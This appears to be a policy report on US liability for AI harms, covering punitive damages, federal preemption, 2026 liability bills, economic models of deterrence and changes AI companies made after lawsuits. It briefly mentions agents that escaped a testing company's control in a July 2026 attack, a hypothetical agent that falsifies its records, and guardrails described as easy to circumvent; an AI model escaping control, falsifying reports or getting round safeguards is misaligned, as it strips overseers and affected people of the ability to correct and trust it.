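| What the carmaker did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
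|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis using the government's value of $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, plus an explanation of how similar studies had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The third carmaker did what an economist would recommend. The change cost $40 million and was worth only $30 million at $3 million per life, so leaving it out would not be negligent under Learned Hand's formula. The median award against this carmaker was still ten times the median against the carmaker that did no analysis. Viscusi suspects that jurors took the $3 million figure as an amount their award should exceed.

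There are good reasons to doubt the size of this effect. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticised the wider body of research that includes these experiments. Exxon largely funded that research while fighting a punitive award against the company. The mock trials were very short and left out the defendant's arguments and its proposals on damages. Real punitive awards are also uncommon. Florida's state courts averaged about 23 a year from 1989 to 1998, and only about 7% of those were in product liability cases. Judges can also cut large awards, as the trial judge did in the GM case.

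The experiments also concern companies that find a danger and leave it in place, so they provide little evidence about companies that fix the dangers they find. Suppose tests would reveal ten dangers in a chatbot, and each one left unfixed leads to a successful lawsuit. At Viscusi's median awards, a developer that never tests pays $1.8 million in each of ten cases, or $18 million in total. One that tests and fixes nine pays $10.8 million for the tenth, even at the highest median award. If it fixes only eight, it pays $21.6 million, which is more than if it had never tested. This calculation leaves out the cost of tests and repairs, but it shows why liability could discourage testing more for AI than for cars, since a carmaker can move a fuel tank but developers often cannot fully remove a dangerous behaviour from a language model.

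The evidence from AI companies is mixed, and nobody seems to have measured whether fear of lawsuits makes them test less. The clearest sign that fear of liability affects research comes from social media. In October 2025, a District of Columbia judge found reason to believe that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings about harm to teenagers in order to limit the company's liability, and ruled that privilege did not protect that advice. Meta disputes this account.

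That month, by contrast, OpenAI published data on suicide risk among its users while the Raine family was suing it. It estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or over a million of more than 800 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Any claimant's lawyer can now quote that figure. Leading developers also publish safety tests when they release new models, though that might change if juries start returning large verdicts.

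### Ways to protect or require safety testing

US evidence law already gives some protection to companies that fix problems. If a developer adds a filter after an accident, a claimant generally cannot use the filter to prove that the earlier version was defective. But this rule mostly covers the repair, not the tests that showed the need for it.

Lawmakers could make developers' safety tests privileged. In 2005, Congress gave similar protection to the safety reports that hospitals prepare for specialist patient safety organisations. A developer might then test more freely and share the results with its competitors. But it could also send every alarming result through the protected channel, and a bereaved family would have to prove what the developer knew without those results. Attorneys general would also lose evidence for their deception cases.

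Viscusi proposes a narrower safe harbour for analyses that follow the government's methods and use the government's value for a life. If the analysis showed that a safety feature was not worth its cost, the company could show it to the jury, but the claimant could not introduce it separately. This might work for fuel tanks, where engineers have decades of crash data. For a chatbot, the developer would have to estimate how many injuries a safeguard prevents, and it benefits from a low estimate. The $3 million monitoring team described earlier is well worth its cost if it prevents two injuries a year at $5 million each. If the developer estimates that the team prevents one injury every two years, the benefit falls to $2.5 million a year, which is less than the team costs.

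Mandatory reporting would leave companies less choice about what to reveal. California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, though it exempts those reports from public records requests. But a company can report only the problems it finds, so a reporting duty alone can give it a reason not to look for them. Lawmakers would also have to require testing, and someone would have to decide which tests are good enough for a technology that changes every few months.

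The penalty for failing to report a defect also has to be large enough to deter companies from withholding information. GM paid $35 million, the maximum fine, for failing to report an ignition-switch defect that had caused thirteen documented deaths. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $9.1 million per life, those deaths were a loss of about $118 million.

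## Federal preemption and proposals to limit or extend liability

Tort law, contract law and most of the consumer statutes used against AI developers so far are state law. Congress can displace them through preemption, because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over conflicting state law. A broad preemption statute could free AI developers from more law than the banking and employment carve-outs, which mainly removed guidance and federal enforcement.

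### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption takes three forms:

1. Express preemption: Congress states in a statute which state laws it displaces.
2. Field preemption: Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. Nuclear safety is the usual example.
3. Conflict preemption: a company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

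For medical devices, preemption depends on how closely the FDA has reviewed the product. The device statute expressly bars state requirements that differ from federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court applied that clause to bar a suit over a catheter the FDA had approved after full review. But in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it let a patient sue over a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared only as substantially equivalent to an older product. Most AI devices take this second route, and the FDA does not review decision-support software that falls outside the device definition. Developers of such software avoid the cost of review, but they cannot use FDA approval as a defence if an injured patient sues.

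An agency's decision not to regulate usually does not preempt state law. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued the maker of a boat motor after its propeller killed his wife, arguing that it should have had a guard. The Coast Guard had considered requiring guards but decided against it in 1990. The Supreme Court unanimously let the suit proceed. The Coast Guard had found too little evidence for a national rule but had not decided against the use of guards, and the maker could have fitted one without breaking any federal rule.

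A federal rule can block a liability claim if the agency deliberately protects companies' freedom to choose among options. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Department of Transportation had let carmakers choose among restraint systems so that airbags would be introduced gradually. The Supreme Court therefore blocked a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag.

The banking agencies' exclusion of generative and agentic AI, made in non-binding guidance, looks much more like the Coast Guard's decision. The agencies called the technology novel, told banks to choose their own controls, and planned to ask for comments. National banks have a separate defence, because federal banking law overrides state consumer finance laws that significantly interfere with their powers. It might preempt a state statute on how a national bank must test its AI loan agent, but probably not ordinary negligence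 and contract law. In employment, Title VII expressly preserves state discrimination law, so the EEOC's retreat does not affect the state hiring rules.

### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. PYMNTS reports that the ban covered rules on liability as well as design, and applied to systems that compute any "score, classification, or recommendation" that materially influences a human decision. That wording would have blocked AI hiring rules as well as laws about chatbots. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban that summer. In November, President Trump asked Congress to put a similar provision in the annual defence bill, according to Insurance Journal, but the final bill did not include one.

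On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot preempt state law by order alone, so the order directs the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also puts at risk some of the broadband funding of states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. The task force can argue that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. The second argument has been harder to win since *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs even though nearly all the farmers affected were in other states.

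The task force's own achievements are hard to judge. *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its suit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools. Such a statement gives the judge the government's view but isn't binding, and the task force may not have written it. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a federal proposal in July that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

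The Justice Department created another task force in November to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Attorney General Todd Blanche opposes new AI laws because he thinks existing ones are enough (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). For people injured by AI, much of that existing law is state tort law. The executive order does not obviously threaten it, since negligence law is not specific to AI, and negligence claims would remain if a court struck down a state's chatbot statute.

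### Preemption bills in 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have preempted state laws on developing AI, but not on using or deploying it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Laws of general applicability, which should include negligence, would have survived, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says the draft would displace a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

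In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and adds duties for those that earn and spend the most. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says states could not impose new duties on developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The main targets are frontier safety laws such as California's SB 53. Generally applicable laws, rules on how people use AI, and laws protecting minors would still apply.

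In return, large developers would have to publish a safety framework, undergo yearly audits and report dangerous incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the narrower preemption, according to Capitol Releases. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee as of September.

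Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators have a draft bill that combines a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws. Its effect on injured people would depend on whether they could sue for breach of the new duty and whether the override covered state tort law. If only the government could enforce the duty and the override barred tort claims, a family like Adam Raine's would have no case to bring.

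### What the states and the industry want

The attorneys general of 36 states and territories wrote to congressional leaders in November 2025 to oppose a moratorium. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, they argued that broad preemption would undermine states' ability to respond quickly to new risks, such as scams and harmful conversations with children. Insurance Journal reports that Letitia James of New York, who led the effort, wants each state to be free to write its own AI rules. The attorneys general do not oppose federal law as such, and 26 of them asked for a comprehensive federal framework immediately in a letter that the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026).

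OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz want national standards instead of a patchwork of state laws. The American Bankers Association and state bankers' associations made a similar request in 2024, according to Banking Exchange's *Banks Associations Urge Federal AI Law to Supersede State Laws*. They said unclear privacy rules had already placed a heavy compliance burden on banks and left customers with inconsistent protection, and they asked Congress to avoid the same problem with AI.

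The complaint about cost is fair, since a lender in thirty states may have to satisfy thirty sets of rules. But that supports replacing state rules with a federal one, which the 2025 moratorium did not do. The bankers also told the Treasury that they could fit generative AI into their established risk management frameworks, but two years later their regulators excluded it from the best known of those frameworks.

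### Bills that would change who pays

Several bills deal with liability directly. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | Trigger | Duty | Protection | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | An AI system harms someone | Developers must design and warn with reasonable care, keep express promises, and not sell dangerously defective systems | Claimants can sue in federal court | Judiciary Committee |
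| RISE Act (US Senate) | A licensed professional's AI tool makes an error while serving a client | Developers must publish and update technical documents | Developers are immune unless reckless or worse | Commerce Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | A catastrophic risk materialises in a model that a licensed verifier assessed | Verifiers must hold a federal licence and assess the model | Verifiers are immune except for wilful misconduct | Energy and Commerce Committee |
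| SB 3444 (Illinois) | A frontier model causes mass casualties or vast property damage | Developers must publish safety and transparency reports | Developers are immune unless they acted intentionally or recklessly | Not enacted |

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would treat every AI system as a product. Its definition of AI is broad enough to cover a bank's scoring regression as well as its loan agent. A claimant alleging a design defect would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative design, but a court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened. The bill's definition of harm includes financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, which negligence law often excludes.

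The AI LEAD Act would also prohibit contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, so the cap that left the hardware shop $497,600 out of pocket would probably be unenforceable. A deployer that had not modified or deliberately misused the system could leave the federal case if the developer was a party and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent, the deployer could be liable in its place. The act would preempt state law only where the two conflicted, and stronger state protections would remain in force.

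Supporters of the Durbin-Hawley bill argue that people hurt by AI should be able to reach a jury "just as they can with any other product", in the words of the trial lawyers' association quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it passed, which Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says could raise due process concerns.

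Senator Cynthia Lummis's *RISE Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would give AI developers immunity in exchange for disclosing information about their models. A developer must publish a model card, which describes the model's data, tests and limits, and a model specification, which includes its hidden instructions and the guidance given to people who rated its answers. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety. It must also tell professionals about known failures. If it does not update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, it loses its immunity for harm that the delay causes.

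Doctors and lawyers would learn things about their tools that developers now often keep private. In exchange, their patients and clients would have one fewer party to sue. The act requires developers to disclose how well their models perform but sets no minimum standard for performance, and no agency would check the disclosures before an accident.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make it very hard to sue the firms that verify frontier models, though the developer would remain liable. A claimant would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and would get no discovery until the verifier had had a chance to seek dismissal and the judge had ruled on any such motion. Without this immunity, few firms might agree to assess the models, because an auditing firm could not easily insure itself against a billion-dollar catastrophe.

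Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed, would have gone furthest in limiting developers' liability. It covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. At $5 million per injury, a careless developer could owe $495 million for 99 serious injuries but nothing for 100 if it had published the required reports. This is a poor trade for the public because the reports describe precautions without showing that they were adequate. The legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires independent audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

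The federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Durbin and Lummis are leaving the Senate, so other senators would have to reintroduce their bills. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this could bring a federal standard but not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

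### One accident under three laws

Suppose a doctor uses an assistant built on a language model to treat a patient with pneumonia. The assistant summarises 300 pages of records, omits a severe penicillin allergy noted on one page, and recommends a penicillin. The patient is too confused to mention the allergy. She survives with brain damage and losses of $2 million. The developer had published everything the RISE Act requires and had not been reckless.

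| | If the doctor was careless | If the doctor took reasonable care |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | She recovers from the doctor, and perhaps from the developer | She recovers only if she proves the developer careless, or the court treats the software as a product and she proves a defect |
| AI LEAD Act | She recovers from the doctor under state law, and from the developer if she proves a defect or carelessness | She recovers from the developer on the same proof |
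| RISE Act | She recovers from the doctor only | She recovers nothing |

Under the AI LEAD Act, she can point to a good alternative design, because ordinary software could have checked the recommended drug against every allergy in the records. She may also be able to prove a defect more directly, because the act treats a product as defective if it violates a safety statute aimed at the risk in question. Software that recommends a single antibiotic is still legally a device, so her lawyer could argue that the developer violated the device statute even though the FDA had announced that it would not enforce it. If the software met all four criteria for exclusion, it would not be a device and this argument would fail.

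Under the RISE Act, the patient may not recover her full loss even if her doctor was careless. In a state where each party pays only its own share, she would receive $800,000 of her $2 million if a jury put 40% of the fault on the doctor and 60% on the developer. Her best way around the developer's immunity would be to show that the developer had discovered the problem with long records more than 30 days before her treatment without updating its documents, and that her doctor would have checked the allergy list if the documents had been updated.

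## Whether legal exposure makes AI systems better aligned

The bills before Congress would change who pays when an AI system hurts somebody. This would affect how AI systems behave only if developers and deployers act differently when they expect to pay. Economists have modelled this kind of decision since the 1970s, and there is some evidence from other industries on how companies respond.

### Expected harm and expected liability

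Under Learned Hand's formula, a precaution is worth taking if its cost B is less than P × L, the probability of the harm times its size. A company that cares only about money instead compares B with q × P × L, where q is the chance that it has to pay if the harm happens. That chance is below one because victims may not know what hurt them, may not sue, or may fail to prove their case.

Suppose an AI agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, and a precaution costing $5,000 a year would remove that risk. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, so the precaution is worth twice its cost. But if q, the share of expected harm the company would have to pay for, is 20%, its expected liability is only $2,000 a year. The company would then expect to save $3,000 a year by skipping the precaution, and would take it only if q were above 50%.

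A court can correct this by multiplying damages by 1/q, which is five here. The company would then pay $50 million when it lost, and its expected liability would return to $10,000.

| Situation | Expected payment without the precaution | Does the company spend $5,000? |
|---|---|---|
| It always pays for the harm | $10,000 | Yes |
| It pays one time in five | $2,000 | No |
| It pays one time in five, and the court multiplies damages by five | $10,000 | Yes |
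| The same, but the company has only $20 million | $4,000 | No |

In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economic research, Shavell (2005) argues that a firm that dumps toxic waste at night, for example, should pay more than the harm it causes because it will often escape liability. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability.

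In setting punitive damages, US law puts more weight on how reprehensible the conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is than on how likely the harm was to go unnoticed. A jury is therefore more likely to punish a developer over a child's death than over an agent that falsifies its records. Under the economists' reasoning, the false records call for the larger multiplier because they are less likely to be noticed.

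The Supreme Court has also limited punitive damages, saying in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards will be constitutional if they are much more than nine times the compensation. Adding a punitive award of nine times the compensation brings total damages to ten times the harm, which is enough only if q is at least 10%. In the earlier example, where a chatbot harms 1,000 people and ten get past a motion to dismiss, q is about 1%, so total damages would have to be 100 times the harm.

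### What courts cannot see

Under negligence law, a company pays for harm only if its care fell below the required standard. Shavell points out that this gives the company too little reason to improve anything a court cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. A judge can easily see whether a chatbot has an age check, but can hardly tell whether the developer chose its training examples well. Negligence law therefore probably encourages visible safeguards more than better training. Strict liability avoids this problem because the company pays for the harm even if it was careful, so it gains from any precaution that works.

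Negligence law also gives a careful company no reason to limit how widely it releases a product. In the earlier example of a chatbot that contributes to four serious injuries a year, a developer that hires the monitoring team has taken reasonable care, so the victims bear the $10 million annual cost of the two remaining injuries.

The usual rule on causation distorts incentives in another way. Suppose 100 people each suffer a $5 million loss after talking to a chatbot, and better training would have protected 40 of them, though nobody can tell which 40. Each claimant has only a 40% chance of being someone better training would have protected, so they all lose, and the developer pays nothing for $200 million of avoidable harm. If better training would have protected 60, every claimant wins and the developer pays $500 million for $300 million of avoidable harm. Some courts have instead made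 companies pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm, which would make the total equal the avoidable harm in both cases.

Liability can lead companies to take too much care as well as too little. If courts sometimes misjudge how careful a company was, a company that only just meets the legal standard risks having to pay full damages. It may then spend more on precautions than they are worth.

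### Choosing between liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that favour either liability or regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it could escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to administer.

Liability has an advantage over regulation if companies understand their risks better than regulators do, because it lets them choose their own precautions. A developer has the training data and logs, and can run new tests. The banking agencies' reason for excluding generative AI, that it changes too quickly, partly relies on this difference in knowledge. But liability also depends on what victims know. Shavell's later survey gives the example of people exposed to an invisible, odourless carcinogen, who cannot sue over a harm they have not noticed. Job applicants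 who don't know that software rejected them have the same difficulty.

Customers can sometimes make both liability and regulation unnecessary by refusing to buy dangerous products. This works if they can compare the risks of competing products. If they know only the average risk of chatbots, a developer cannot charge more for a safer one. People injured by a stranger's AI agent cannot protect themselves this way, because they did not buy the agent.

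The second factor, inability to pay, matters because a company cannot lose more than it owns. In the opening example, a start-up with $4 million would expect to lose at most $4,000 a year even if every victim sued and won, so it would still skip the $5,000 precaution. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) argues that this problem is especially serious for AI legal services, which often come from young companies with little money. It can also affect developers with millions of users, such as Character Technologies, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

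Insurance could help, because a company pays for its risks through premiums before anyone is hurt. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that this depends on how well the insurer can see how careful the company is and whether it adjusts the premium to match. Few AI insurers appear to check closely. Shavell discusses a tax on risk as an alternative. A firm with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm could pay only a tenth of the damages, but it could afford a $10,000 tax equal to the expected harm. To set such a tax for AI, the government would have to estimate the chance of an accident that may never have happened before.

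The third factor, the chance of escaping a lawsuit, is q in the model. Liability usually does better on the fourth, running costs, because courts act only after something goes wrong, and sending an inspector to every shop with a chatbot would be wasteful. But individual cases can be extremely expensive, as the publishers' fourteen or more discovery motions against OpenAI and Microsoft show.

Shavell concluded that liability is suited to ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment also need regulation. In a second paper that year, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. The existence of tort law is therefore a weak argument for a regulatory carve-out.

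The EEOC's retreat is the hardest of the public carve-outs to defend by these factors. Applicants rarely know why an employer rejected them, and winning a disparate-impact case brings them little money, so most employers can expect not to be sued. The exclusion of generative AI from bank guidance is easier to defend, since a large bank can pay for most mistakes and now faces examiners' questions again. In medicine, an injured patient at least knows who treated her, and the doctor usually has insurance, but neither of them knows the software's error rate, which a premarket review could have established. The insurance exclusions make the second factor worse by leaving small deployers with only their own assets to pay large liabilities.

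### Catastrophes that no company could pay for

A developer's inability to pay damages is most serious in a catastrophe. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance coverage, so the developer would have no more financial reason to prevent ten million deaths than one million.

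In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using punitive damages to "pull forward" the liability that courts could never collect after a catastrophe. Courts would add these damages in cases about smaller accidents that have something in common with the catastrophe. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he writes that developers and deployers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

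Suppose a developer worth $50 billion trains a system with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so its expected loss is $5 million a year. It will not pay for a $20 million precaution that halves the risk, even though the precaution would reduce the expected harm by $50 million. Suppose the same weakness also has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing an accident small enough for a court to deal with. If the developer had to pay about $10 billion in punitive damages for such an accident, its expected liability would rise by $100 million a year and it would buy the precaution.

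The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the kind of case Weil has in mind. The direct losses appear to have been modest, but the agents had escaped the control of the company testing them, and more capable agents might do far more damage. Under his proposal, a court would consider the risk of that greater damage as well as Hugging Face's losses. The penalties California is seeking depend on the number of violations, which has little to do with that risk.

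Weil also supports strict liability for dangerous AI. The Noema article compares developing frontier AI with keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, activities for which US law already holds people strictly liable. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* adds that state legislatures could tell their courts to apply strict liability to particular kinds of AI harm.

Critics have raised several difficulties, some of which Weil accepts:

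- Developers might prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a danger, and says the formula should depend heavily on how far preventing one also prevents the other.
- Some catastrophes may come without warning. A post on the site of LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that liability has trouble with these risks, because there would be no earlier case in which to award punitive damages.
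- One company's progress may push its competitors to move faster and take less care. The same post says it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to make the first company pay for what follows.

The punitive award could also be more than the developer can pay. If the small accident in the example happened once in 1,000 years instead of once in 100, the award would have to be $100 billion, twice what the developer is worth. To set the award, a jury would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, choosing between experts whose estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand. If the accident caused $10 million of damage, even the original $10 billion award would be 1,000 times the compensation, far above the ratio in *State Farm*.

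Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators write proper rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. For catastrophes, Shavell's factors support van der Merwe and his colleagues, because liability performs worst when a company could not pay for the harm, and a regulator can require a precaution without waiting for an accident. Weil's proposal would be more useful as an addition to regulation, or as a substitute if Congress continues to require very little.

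### Evidence from medicine

The best evidence on liability comes from health care, where researchers can sometimes compare similar patients with different rights to sue. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over negligent treatment at military hospitals, but family members treated there can. When the government closed a base hospital, some of its patients had to go to civilian hospitals, where everyone can sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these differences to estimate the effects of immunity from lawsuits.

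There is suggestive evidence from a military health programme that immunity from lawsuits reduces spending on inpatient care by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the reduction appears to have come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*. The prospect of a lawsuit therefore made doctors do more, without visible benefit. The programme costs $50 billion a year, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*, so even a small change in how doctors practise can have a large effect on spending.

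By contrast, Zabinski and Black found that preventable injuries in hospitals gradually became more common in five states that capped malpractice damages in the early 2000s, compared with states that had not introduced caps. The two findings are compatible, since doctors may order useless tests for fear of being sued while hospitals invest in better procedures to reduce their legal costs. AI developers may be more like hospitals than doctors, because a developer can change how a system behaves in millions of conversations at once.

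Liability can also stop companies from making products at all. Around 1990, jaw joint implants failed in many patients, and their maker went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer that accounted for a tiny fraction of the implants' price. Suppliers became reluctant to sell to implant makers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that patenting of medical implants fell by roughly a third relative to other medical devices, but found no significant effect on patenting of the polymers themselves.

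A developer of language models is in a position like DuPont's. In the hardware shop example, the developer earned $2,400 a year from a shop whose chatbot caused a loss of $400,000. If its contract did not protect it from liability for such losses, the developer might refuse to supply shops that sell chemicals or clinics that treat depression. The company with the least to gain from a use of AI could then decide whether anyone gets to use AI that way. Patients would be worse off overall if the clinic's chatbot helped more of them than it hurt.

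Lawsuits also affect companies that have not been sued. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched lawsuits against leading medical device firms with the products those firms launched. Defendants introduced fewer new products, and so did other firms that made the same kind of device. They found no such decline in other categories and no fall in patenting, which suggests that firms kept inventing but became more selective about what they sold. The effect on patients is unclear, because some of the missing products might have been dangerous.

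### What AI companies changed after lawsuits

Character Technologies and OpenAI have both made major changes since families began suing them.

| Date | Change | What it affects | Pressure shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI restricts sexual conversations with minors | The chatbot's replies | *Garcia*, filed the same day |
| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | What parents can switch off and learn about | *Raine*, filed in August; the FTC's study of companion chatbots |
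| October 2025 | OpenAI updates ChatGPT's default model | Replies to people in distress | The same |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Who may use the product | More family lawsuits; the FTC study; news reports; a Senate bill |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Replies, break reminders and parents' controls | Family lawsuits; the Tumbler Ridge and Florida suits |

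eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company's first restrictions came on the day of the lawsuit. This timing is only weak evidence that the lawsuit prompted them. The company could hardly have designed and built them in a day, so it had probably begun work earlier, although it may have known that a lawsuit was coming.

Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Fortune (2025) also attributes the change at least partly to regulatory scrutiny. The company's statement did not credit the lawsuits, but a defendant has little reason to say publicly that its accusers were right. SiliconANGLE expected the ban to cause about 10% of the app's 20 million users to leave.

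There is somewhat better evidence that a lawsuit influenced OpenAI. Bloomberg Government reported that the Raine family sued the company on the same day it published a post about people in crisis. In the post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so now. It also admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the company's rules.

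Some of the improvements described in that post came before the lawsuit. OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm. GPT-5, released earlier in August, gave at least 25% fewer bad responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, by the company's own measure. The lawsuit cannot have caused that improvement, but fear of being sued might have.

OpenAI's subsequent changes closely addressed the family's allegations. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that an update reduced responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour by 65–80%. OpenAI deployed the update on 3 October, five weeks after the lawsuit, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In 2026 it added a feature that helps ChatGPT recognise danger that builds up over a conversation. The feature covers self-harm and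 harm to others, the subjects of most of the injury suits. OpenAI says it may later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where there have been far fewer claimants.

These figures come from the developer, which measured the system against its own standard of good behaviour rather than one set by an outside regulator. The update may still have been a large improvement, but a court or a customer would largely have to trust the developer about its size.

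OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the company places users in ChatGPT for Teens if they give an age under 18 or if its system estimates that they are minors. The company wants the chatbot to avoid romantic talk with these users, to avoid fostering emotional reliance on it, and never to suggest that it feels anything. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) adds that the chatbot suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, and that parents can set hours when it is unavailable.

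Age checks are a weak point for both Character.AI and OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that there were questions about how Character.AI would verify ages even while child safety advocates were praising the ban. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its automated systems make mistakes. Two months after ChatGPT for Teens came out, eight states sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints describe some of the company's guardrails as easy to circumvent.

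Lawsuits, regulators, reporters and legislators all pushed these companies in the same direction at about the same time. Separating their effects would require comparing developers that families had sued with similar developers that they had not, but both groups saw the same news coverage. The most reasonable conclusion is that lawsuits sped up some changes and directed attention to particular failures. Lawsuits also generated much of the news coverage and gave regulators evidence, so they may have been the source of some of the pressure that Character.AI attributed to others.

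When a court orders a company to change its product, there is less doubt that legal action caused the change. TechRepublic reports that in August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram. That case was about social media, but a court could order a chatbot developer to make similar changes.

### Fixing behaviour, refusing and warning

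A company can reduce its legal exposure without making its system behave better. It can exclude the people most likely to sue, refuse risky questions, add warnings or avoid creating evidence. Its choice depends partly on the kind of claim it fears.

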